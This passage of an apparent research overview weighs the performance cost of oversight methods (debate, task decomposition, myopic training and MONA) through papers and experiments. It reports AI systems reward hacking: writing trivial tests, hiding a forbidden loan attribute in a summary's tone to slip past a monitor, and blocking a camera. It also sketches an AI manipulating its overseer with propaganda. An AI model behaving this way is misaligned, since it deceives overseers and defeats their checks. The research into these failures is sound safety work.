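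The guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover can answer every subquestion in its own argument and that the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. In their example, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective. Overturning a quarter of those studies would remove the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

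The number of training runs debate needs depends heavily on ρ. If an argument has five subclaims at each level and all of them must hold, ρ is 5. In the six-level example, debate then needs on the order of 5⁶ = 15,625 runs before training receives a useful signal, as many as an opponent picking subclaims at random would need to catch a flaw. If instead all five are true and any three would be enough, at least three would have to fail to change the conclusion, so ρ is 5/3 and the number of runs falls to about (5/3)⁶, or 21.

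The estimator also needs a lot of computation, which grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its argument into only a few pieces at a time. The estimator must also be more precise as ρ or the number of levels increases, because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but it could still be a multiple of the prover's effort, and that multiple could matter a great deal to a company.

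Their proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but not how to train one. The procedure for constructing it needs the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. An earlier version of the main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the fault, and the current revision dates from July 2026. Barnes admired the first version's technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that divide problems recursively.

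The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. This is safe because a dishonest prover gains nothing from instability, but some correct answers earn no credit even if both debaters know they are correct. Mathematical proofs are an example, because one false step can invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A contract review would probably need both, since its conclusion may depend on a single definition.

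### Forecasts in place of results

Myopic training gives the overseer a harder job than ordinary training does. This was AI researcher Richard Ngo's main argument against it in 2020. Suppose an assistant sends an email to a client. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the assistant if the reply is good. Training then passes the credit back to the original email. In myopic training, the overseer has to decide how good the email is before anyone has answered it.

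To judge a system's actions well without seeing their results, an overseer has to foresee the methods the system might otherwise have discovered for itself. Ngo thought the overseer might have to be considerably more intelligent than the system. To reward a program for winning at Go, designers only need to recognise a win, but to approve its moves they have to understand why each one is good. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after somebody has tried it.

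Ngo also doubted that the restriction buys much safety. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. He showed that a system trained for the long term would choose the same actions if it received the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts the approval that the system can expect to collect later, so that it doesn't count twice.

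Suppose the assistant can either ask the client for a meeting, which has an approval of 9, or send a price list, which has an approval of 5. Its best next action would have an approval of 10 after the meeting request and 4 after the price list. If γ is 0.9, the formula gives the request a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and the price list a reward of 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The second action is the last, so its reward equals its approval. Over both steps, the total discounted reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the request and 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 for the price list. The long-term system therefore prefers to ask for the meeting, as the myopic one does.

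This shows that approval can encourage the same behaviour as a long-term reward, including dangerous behaviour, but not that it usually does. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the formula works even if the overseer assigns approval at random. A system that maximises random approval acts randomly, and there is no reason to expect it to seek power just because some long-term reward would produce the same actions.

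The formula also does not address the main difficulty, since the overseer has to supply M in either case. Once the approvals exist, turning them into long-term rewards would only make training harder. Shah explained that the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit for later results (credit assignment). A system can learn fixed approval scores directly, while one trained on the converted rewards has to repeat that work. Ngo agreed that myopic training would be better in this case, and said that myopia would look more competitive if assigning credit over long periods turned out to be a major bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

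Shah's main argument for myopia was that small mistakes in approval are less dangerous than small mistakes in reward. His example was a boat in a racing game that went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each action would not have approved of. Ngo replied that a person watching that closely could also have corrected the reward. He also argued that approval of a highly capable system's actions has to depend on their predicted outcomes, so it can go wrong in the same ways as reward. If the overseer approves of whatever they think will lead to more berries, the system learns to do those things, including gaining power.

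They disagreed partly because they had different overseers in mind. Shah expected amplification or debate to produce an overseer stronger than the system, but too slow to use as the product. Such an overseer could recognise good actions by habits and rules of thumb, as people often do, without forecasting every result. He accepted that myopic training would have little or no advantage if the system became stronger than its overseer. Ngo replied that his own objection also applied to stronger overseers, and that the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

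Ngo's point about lost information holds wherever useful results arrive during training. A rival can learn from clients' replies, failed programs and completed sales, while a developer using strictly myopic training has to predict them. The point is much weaker for plans that take decades, because no developer can wait that long to give a reward. The strong overseer Shah describes could reduce the disadvantage, but the developer would have to build it by factorisation or debate and accept the drawbacks of those methods too. Shah's point about credit assignment also holds, although easier credit assignment only helps the model learn from approval and doesn't make the approval easier to produce.

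A compromise, which Ngo called semi-myopia, would let the overseer see how the whole task turned out before scoring each action separately. The overseer could then wait for the client's reply before approving or disapproving of the email. This recovers much of the lost information, and the system still doesn't have to assign credit itself. But if a series of actions tricks the overseer into thinking the result is excellent, the overseer will approve all of them, and the system will learn to repeat the trick. Ngo thought this tradeoff might be worth exploring, though he preferred to add some myopic supervision to otherwise long-term training.

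### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce a system that thinks myopically. A system can receive approval for one action at a time and still plan far ahead, because planning helps it predict which actions the overseer will approve of. For example, if an overseer scores each email an assistant writes by its expected effect on next year's sales, the assistant has to consider that effect to score well.

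Ngo described how an AI system could manipulate its overseer even without long-term rewards. In one example, a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer scores each paragraph before seeing the next. The system plans a successful book that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and an accurate prediction includes the propaganda, which may influence the score. A vaguer prediction would protect the overseer but make the score less useful. Ngo expected this to be a general problem, because an overseer who can predict the details needed to build a rocket can probably also predict those needed to manipulate somebody.

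Hubinger replied that the argument doesn't apply to imitation. A system that learns to copy HCH is scored on how closely its answers match HCH's, so nobody has to evaluate their consequences. Ngo called this reasonable but didn't expect imitative amplification to be competitive with other methods.

Hubinger wants the system's thinking to be myopic to guard against deception. Such a system could still give good long-term advice by imitating people who think about the long term. Critics, drawing on the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that a faithful copy of a long-term planner would be just as dangerous, and that a less faithful one might lose the abilities that made the planner useful. Hubinger responded that the system could instead imitate something that wouldn't deceive anyone, such as HCH, which is too inefficient to run directly. But he also thinks HCH is probably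 not capable enough, so matching unrestricted systems would require a stronger objective that is still safe for a myopic system to pursue. He proposed imitative generalisation as one candidate.

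## Experiments on dividing tasks into parts

Since 2018, researchers have tried to measure how much performance is lost when a task is divided, which arguments about HCH can't settle. They first used toy puzzles and human volunteers, and more recently language models. In the work on amplification and the human trials, researchers deliberately limited what each worker could see, as a safety restriction would. In most of the recent work on teams of AI systems, tasks are divided only to improve performance, and the workers can often share what they find. Those results show which tasks divide well, but they leave out part of the performance lost when workers are isolated.

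### Amplification on five puzzles

The first test of amplification used five algorithmic puzzles. In each, Christiano and colleagues gave a model a large set of facts and asked questions about them. For example, the facts might describe a way of shuffling 64 items, and the question might be where one item ends up after twenty shuffles. Other puzzles involved finding the shortest route through a network or working out the value of a variable from a long list of definitions.

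A short program replaced the human expert. To answer the shuffling question, it queried the model for the item's position after ten shuffles, then for where ten more would move it from that position. A second model learned to split questions, so the program rarely had to run.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Models trained with amplification also learned all five puzzles, but they took modestly more training steps than direct training, in addition to the doubling of compute mentioned earlier.

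The doubling depends on how often the model reuses each answer. Producing one answer took between three and ten calls to each of the two models. The main model then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing it took roughly as long as learning from it. By the same rough count, producing answers and training on each only once would take four to eleven times as long as training alone. In these puzzles, the model could also process a set of facts once and then answer many questions about it. This made training about ten times faster, but it wouldn't help with unrelated questions.

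Amplification needed far less from the expert. The program made between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per puzzle, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. At a minute each, 24,000 decisions would take a human expert 400 hours, while ten million answers would take about 167,000 hours, or more than eighty working years.

These figures come from tasks that suit the method unusually well. The researchers already knew how to split every question, and the subquestions were mostly simpler versions of the original. A model for contract review would have to learn to answer many different kinds of subquestion, including some that no customer would ask. Christiano and colleagues accept that their experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks. The experiments also compared amplification with training on correct answers, which would not exist for the tasks amplification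 is meant for. A commercial rival would probably train on a stand-in reward instead, and nobody measured how much training that would take.

### Dividing work among people

In late 2018, Ought tested dividing tasks among people. It ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw only a small piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or write subquestions for others. Questions that took one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or about twelve times as long. If those figures are elapsed time, the increase in labour was even larger, because several people took part. The organisers thought that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

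In another trial, 98 people signed up to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then left the code and notes for the next person. They took 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four. The low success rate is hard to interpret, because 15 of the problems received fewer than five turns and some participants couldn't have solved them alone either. But the trial showed how errors persist when nobody has time to understand the whole. One chain reached 41 people without a solution, probably in part because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found. Spending some of the ten minutes preparing a clear next step for the following person helped.

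A twelvefold overhead would be far too high for a product that had to divide every customer's question, but amplification divides questions only during training, so it can tolerate more waste. Christiano and colleagues point out that the division need not be efficient as long as it helps at all. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one, the model can improve by training on their answers.

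Ought (2020) later tested whether people could at least judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert was at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and in both cases argued for it with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

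The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median probability of 50%, so they had no useful prior opinion. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Each claim took about 32 judgements to assess, although the review was short enough for one person to read.

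Even this result was fragile, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after seeing the data, and the best rule relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. Under a more moderate rule, accuracy fell to 59%. The trial also could not show that subclaims helped. When judges saw the claim with all its supporting quotations in a single step, the procedure accepted nine true claims and two false ones, too similar to the result with subclaims to show a difference.

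The mistakes all happened because the decisive evidence didn't fit into a short quotation. One expert defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting the reviewer's words "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it clear that the characters were older, but no short passage did. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film sound original without ever calling it original. In the contract example, someone who read only isolated clauses could miss that the agreement was one-sided if its bias came from dozens of slightly unfavourable terms.

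### Language models and smaller steps

EleutherAI, an open research group, tested dividing tasks into parts on GPT-3, a 2020 language model that was poor at arithmetic. The researchers gave it calculations with one to three levels of nesting. In one condition it had to answer immediately, and in the other it could write out each intermediate result.

| Levels of nesting | Answer at once | Step by step |
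|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Dividing the calculation made the model four times as accurate at one level and about eleven times as accurate at three, though it still got most of the harder calculations wrong. To check whether the extra computation explained the improvement, the researchers also had the model process blank text of the same length before answering, which didn't help.

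A harder version used separate prompts to split up a mathematical function and to combine the results. Each level of splitting multiplied the number of pieces, and accuracy fell from 22% with one level to 1% with three. Worked solutions also didn't help the model with word problems that had five possible answers. It got 21% to 22% right, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suggests that the individual steps were still too hard. For example, the model had to work out that distance is speed multiplied by time. GPT-3's arithmetic is now only of historical interest, but the limitation is more general, since dividing a task doesn't help if the pieces are still too hard.

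### The price of separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured both the lost performance and what a developer gets in return, which none of the experiments above did. The benefit it measured was faithfulness, meaning how well a model's written reasoning reflects the way it actually reached its answer. An overseer who reads unfaithful reasoning may approve an answer that the model chose for some other reason.

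Researchers compared three ways for a model to reason before answering. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning freely. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another in the same text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, where it can't see the original question. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore with this last method, for example, the model answers separately when each band formed. It is then given the original question along with the two dates.

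All the tests used one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. Some questions required combining several facts, and others covered elementary science or common misconceptions. The model got 79.7% right when it saw example questions but did no written reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a corrupted step | Truncation score | Accuracy lost to misleading cues |
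|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 10.8 | 11.3 points |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 11.7 | 16.0 points |
| Decomposition in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 20.5 | 3.6 points |

For the corruption test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably isn't relying on its written reasoning. For the truncation score, they cut the reasoning short at each step and asked the model for an answer. The score is higher if the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer.

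The misleading cues test whether something outside the stated reasoning affects the answer. In one version, the user says they think a wrong answer is correct. In the other, the correct choice in every example question is "A". If the cue lowers the model's accuracy but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. The last column averages the accuracy losses from both versions.

Writing the reasoning as subquestions lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, or about five questions out of 1,200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit is that the share of answers that change after a corrupted step rises by 19.1 points. However, the truncation score barely changes, and misleading cues do more harm than before.

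Using separate contexts lowers accuracy by a further 3.8 points. For each of those points, sensitivity to corrupted steps rises by 1.3 points, the truncation score rises by 2.3, and the damage from misleading cues falls by 3.3. Separate contexts therefore account for nearly all of the lost accuracy, but also for all of the protection against misleading cues. The model gets 18.2% of answers wrong, compared with 14.0% with chain of thought, a 30% increase in errors.

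Part of the performance loss came from badly written subquestions. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, received no useful answer, and repeated it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the model instructions and examples but did not train it to divide questions, so they don't know whether training would reduce the loss.

The ranking also changes when users mislead the model. If the user suggests a wrong answer, accuracy falls by 21.3 points with chain of thought, by 29.1 with decomposition in one context, and by 9.2 with separate contexts. Subtracting these losses from the accuracies in the table leaves about 65%, 57% and 73%. Suppose a fraction f of users suggest a wrong answer and the rest suggest nothing. Separate contexts then do better than chain of thought if

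81.8 − 9.2f > 86.0 − 21.3f

which holds when f is above about 0.35. Few products would have so many misleading users. But a company whose customers often want to hear that a contract is safe might find that isolation improves its results.

The corruption test has a weakness as a measure of safety. If corrupting one step changes the answer, the model relies on its reasoning, but one wrong step can also spoil the answer. Chain of thought may resist corrupted steps partly because the model can correct mistakes. Some of the measured gain in faithfulness and some of the lost accuracy could therefore have the same cause. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning to check. Their evidence from misleading cues is less open to this objection, because a cue that changes an answer without appearing in the reasoning is a clear failure of faithfulness.

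### Teams of agents

An agent is an AI model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program editor, reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers now often give a task to several agents at once. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

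The team closest to factorisation has a central coordinator that divides the task among workers, who report to it and don't talk to one another. In a decentralised team, the workers discuss the task among themselves, and a hybrid team combines discussion with a coordinator. In an independent team, each agent works alone and the system joins their outputs. All the systems had the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning rounds.

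| Benchmark | Single agent | Coordinator and workers | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (coordinator) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

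In financial analysis, the coordinator could send one agent to read regulatory news, another to read company filings and a third to study the effects on operations. The agents could work thoroughly without waiting for each other, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the sources one at a time and did not explore any of them deeply enough.

In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A coordinator split the same job among three workers. One looked up the recipe, which takes no effort, and another checked the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only the third did anything useful, and the team used much of its limited budget on messages.

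Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, success changed by −0.3% relative to a single agent, so dividing a task was about as likely to hurt as to help. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to explain this and concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is too little left to gain. This rule fits the averages only loosely. The best team gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where the single agent was below the threshold, and a decentralised team still improved on the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent was well above it. The model explains only 37% of the variation in held-out results, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on those tests mean little. If the threshold is roughly right, dividing tasks will help less as single agents improve.

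Teams also cost more to run. Kim and colleagues report an overhead of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised teams, 285% for teams with a coordinator and 515% for hybrid teams. These percentages are only a rough guide to cost, because the paper variously treats overhead as extra reasoning turns, messages and extra tokens (the pieces of text by which developers measure and pay for a model's work). If a team with a coordinator used 285% more tokens on financial analysis, it would cost 3.85 times as much per task and succeed 1.8 times as often. Each correct analysis would then cost about twice as much. A bank might pay that for answers it couldn't otherwise get.

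Kim and colleagues also cite a report from Anthropic that agents consume 15 times more tokens. They don't give the baseline, so it's unclear how much of the increase comes from dividing the work.

These experiments did not test a safety restriction. Every worker was a full agent that used tools and took many steps of its own, and nobody measured whether an overseer could judge its work more easily. A developer who wanted easier oversight would have to give the workers narrower questions and less context, and might lose some of the gain on financial analysis.

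### A million steps

Much stricter isolation can work on the right task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests from 2025, leading models that tried to write out whole solutions usually failed beyond five or six disks.

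The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, since those often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

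If the model is right with probability p on each move, and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the probability of getting all s moves right is at least

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

provided that p is above one half and errors are independent. Suppose the model makes one mistake in a thousand moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing. A lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%. Three votes per move come to a little over three million calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

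Voting becomes much more expensive if each agent handles more moves, because whole sequences of moves must then match. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each agent m moves multiplies the cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, apart from a small saving on votes. At the same error rate, that factor is 2.7 for a thousand moves and about 22,000 for ten thousand. On this task, extreme division was therefore cheaper as well as more reliable. It also let the researchers use a cheap model. They calculated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake.

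The same voting method could reduce errors in a large tree of questions. In the earlier example of 15,625 answers that must all be right, requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of a correct conclusion from 21% to 99.98% and roughly double the number of calls. But voting can't correct mistakes that all copies of a model share. Even in this uniform puzzle, a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If a model were trying to deceive its overseer, its copies might all vote for the same deception.

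Meyerson and colleagues argue that isolated steps would be easier to audit and would make it harder for agents to collude, but they did not test this. They also gave the model the strategy, so it only had to follow instructions. They have begun to let models divide problems themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. An unrestricted rival would write that program and avoid the three million calls.

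### When dividing a task pays

A long sequence of dependent steps need not be an obstacle to dividing a task if each step is easy and the next worker gets the complete current state. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in Minecraft to each action depending on the one before, but the moves in the Towers of Hanoi depend on one another just as strictly, and that puzzle divides almost perfectly. In the puzzle, unlike in Minecraft, a short description of the disks contains everything the next worker needs, and no worker has an unnecessary job.

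Dividing a task helps most when workers can study separate sources and a coordinator can combine their findings, as in financial analysis. It causes almost no loss when a model only has to write its reasoning as subquestions in a single context. Hiding the original question from the model lowered accuracy by about four points on short factual questions. Losses are likely to be larger when important evidence is spread thinly across a text, as in the film reviews, or when coordination takes more effort than the task itself.

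The benchmarks used by Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a developer's success rate suffers if it must divide every task and its rival need not. If all six benchmarks count equally, a developer that always uses a coordinator and workers succeeds on 44% of tasks, and one that always uses a single agent succeeds on about 46%. A rival that picks the better of the two for each benchmark succeeds on 50%. The restriction would not lower the developer's success rate if it sold only financial analysis, but would lower it by 29 percentage points if all its work resembled the planning tasks in Minecraft.

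## Experiments on myopic training and step-by-step feedback

Ngo and Shah's 2020 debate about myopic training relied on reasoning about how such systems might behave, but Farquhar and colleagues have since trained some using Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). This method trains a system on one step at a time, so any foresight that training adds has to come from the overseer's forecasts. Other researchers have compared rewarding the steps of a solution with rewarding its final answer. Their experiments rarely involve myopia, but they give some idea of the disadvantages of judging individual steps.

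### How MONA changes the training objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the discounted sum of rewards from the first section, while purely myopic training keeps only r₁. MONA adds the overseer's approval. If I₁ is the immediate reward for the first action and A₁ is its approval, the system maximises

I₁ + A₁

Training then does the same for each later step, separately.

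An intermediate version lets rewards flow back over a limited number of steps, M. Counting so that M = 1 is MONA, the system maximises the expected value of

I₁ + γI₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹I_M + A_M

Approval now accounts for effects beyond the horizon. A low discount factor also makes a system more short-sighted, but it reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. The M-step version can give nearby rewards almost full weight and still ignore all rewards after step M.

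These changes need little new code. Developers collect attempts at the task as usual, split each attempt into single steps, add approval to the reward for each step, and run the normal update. The extra expense comes from producing the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well such a system can perform. If the approval for an action equals the reward that the best possible strategy would go on to earn, MONA finds an optimal strategy. If the approval equals the reward that some expert would go on to earn, the system does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. A system that copied the expert could at best match them. Both results assume that training finds the best solution to its objective, and both measure performance by the same reward that ordinary training uses.

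The paper also proves that MONA removes an agent's incentive to act now to set up later rewards, but not its incentive to influence the approval of its current action.

### Three tasks with a loophole

The first experiment was a programming task with two steps. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a problem description and wrote ten tests, then wrote a program to solve the problem. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The model had already had extensive training on similar problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

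Suppose the model can write an easy set of tests, all of which its program will pass, or a thorough set, of which it will pass 60%. Both sets are correct and get full marks, worth 0.2 in the paper's weighting. Leaving aside discounting and the length penalty, ordinary training credits the easy set with 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 and the thorough set with 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. MONA credits each with 0.2, so the model has no reason to prefer either set.

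After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on tests kept out of training. The researchers ran each method ten times and plotted the scores without stating final figures, so the results show the direction of the difference but give no percentage for an alignment tax.

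In the second task, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out a personal characteristic it was not supposed to use, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that using the characteristic would raise the score. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the characteristic through the tone of the summary, which a monitor did not detect. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information.

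The third task takes place on a grid of sixteen squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. But if the system first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both. An attempt lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalty for the extra steps is always smaller than the reward for the second box.

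The grid is simple enough for the researchers to vary both the horizon and the quality of the approval. With accurate approval, MONA produced the intended behaviour, while longer horizons led the system to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the system needed a longer horizon to perform well, but they could still find one that avoided hacking. When they made the camera harder to block, they could use longer horizons before hacking appeared. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon and might give up performance they could safely have kept.

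A longer horizon does not always improve performance either. Farquhar and colleagues built a small decision problem in which a system that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

MONA could also correct a system that had already learned to cheat. When the researchers applied it to a system that always blocked the camera, the system learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch took. If this held for large models, a developer could put off the restriction until hacking became a problem and would lose less to rivals in the meantime. But somebody would have to notice the hacking, and MONA is most useful for hacking that people can't detect.

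### Two measures of the cost

In the programming task, MONA does worse than ordinary training on the reward used in training but better on the held-out tests. Its commercial appeal depends on how customers judge the results. A customer who only checks whether a program passes the tests that came with it would prefer the model with ordinary training, while one who runs the program on real data would prefer the model trained with MONA. Competition would therefore push developers away from MONA most strongly where customers can't easily tell good work from work that only looks good.

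The researchers built a reward hack into these tasks, which favours MONA. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, acknowledged on AXRP in 2025 that they had studied situations where the method helps performance. He did not claim that it could match ordinary reinforcement learning when the reward is well specified. The experiments show that MONA can improve performance, but not how often it would do so in commercial work.

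A fourth task, which the researchers left out of their main results, was inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models sometimes tried this, but under both methods they settled on bidding up to their limits, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

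The comparison also leaves out the main expense of myopic training, which is producing the forecasts behind the step rewards. Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same step rewards to isolate the effect of myopia, but a commercial rival using ordinary training could do without the forecasts.

### Strategies an overseer would not approve

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make a move like AlphaGo's 37th difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and follows computer Go, wasn't sure this was a good example. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it. Filan thought some opening moves discovered by later programs were better examples, because people might have to look ten moves ahead to see why they worked. Since a typical game lasts about 200 moves, fairly modest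 lookahead might still be enough for an overseer to approve them.

He suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as approval, and measuring how far the program could surpass the amateur. Lindner called this a great proposal. It would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA much more cleanly than the existing experiments do, because Go has an exact rule for who has won, so the measured reward matches the real goal.

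Lindner expected that MONA could still produce systems well beyond human ability, because people can recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. He finds research proposals, for example, much easier to evaluate than to write. A developer that sells research assistance might therefore lose little by using MONA. The loss could be greater in work where an automatic test can confirm that a strategy succeeds even though no expert understands why.

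Single-step hacking also remains possible. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can accurately evaluate. For systems far more capable than people, the steps might have to be very short, which would increase the number of forecasts needed.

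The researchers advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommended more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them all. If ordinary training penalises a system whenever a weak monitor catches it misbehaving, the system may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. The researchers compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with weak antibiotics.

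### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the contract reviewer from the first section, whose lawyer has to score a checklist before the review begins.

| Source of approval | How the lawyer scores the checklist | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Her own plan | Imagines finishing the review herself and asks whether the checklist would help | Rules out plans she couldn't complete |
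| Her forecast for the system | Predicts how useful the checklist will be if the system continues | Rules out plans whose value she can't see |
| A stronger predictor | Asks a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing the trick behind it |
| Her own completed review | Finishes the review, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the resulting score | The system may nudge her into completing a hack |
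| The system's simulated review | Lets the system finish in a simulation and scores the result | Incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| The actual result | Waits for the real review and assigns credit as ordinary training would | Identical to ordinary training |

The MONA paper predicts that the second method will be the right choice in many cases, and its main experiments use that method. With methods further down the table, approval depends more on results, which generally raises measured reward and reduces safety. A developer under competitive pressure could therefore give up the restriction gradually, by changing how it produces approval, and still describe its training as MONA.

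Filan and Lindner discussed how the third method could fail if an overseer foresees that a hack will score highly but doesn't foresee the trick behind the score. For example, an overseer might reward a system for setting up a company, correctly expecting it to be profitable but not realising that the profits will depend on something improper. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't reward the hack, and neither will one who foresees both the score and the trick. Lindner thought the failure was unlikely if a person imagined how the plan would unfold, but he agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

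The researchers tested a version of the fourth method on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model completed each task from the system's summary, and the result of the copy's decision served as the approval for the summary. The system could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the hack returned.

### Replacing ideal approval with a learned overseer

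For accurate approval in the camera task, the researchers took a strategy that already behaved as intended and calculated how much reward it would go on to earn from each position. A real overseer wouldn't have these figures. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace them with a learned model's predictions.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval |
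|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

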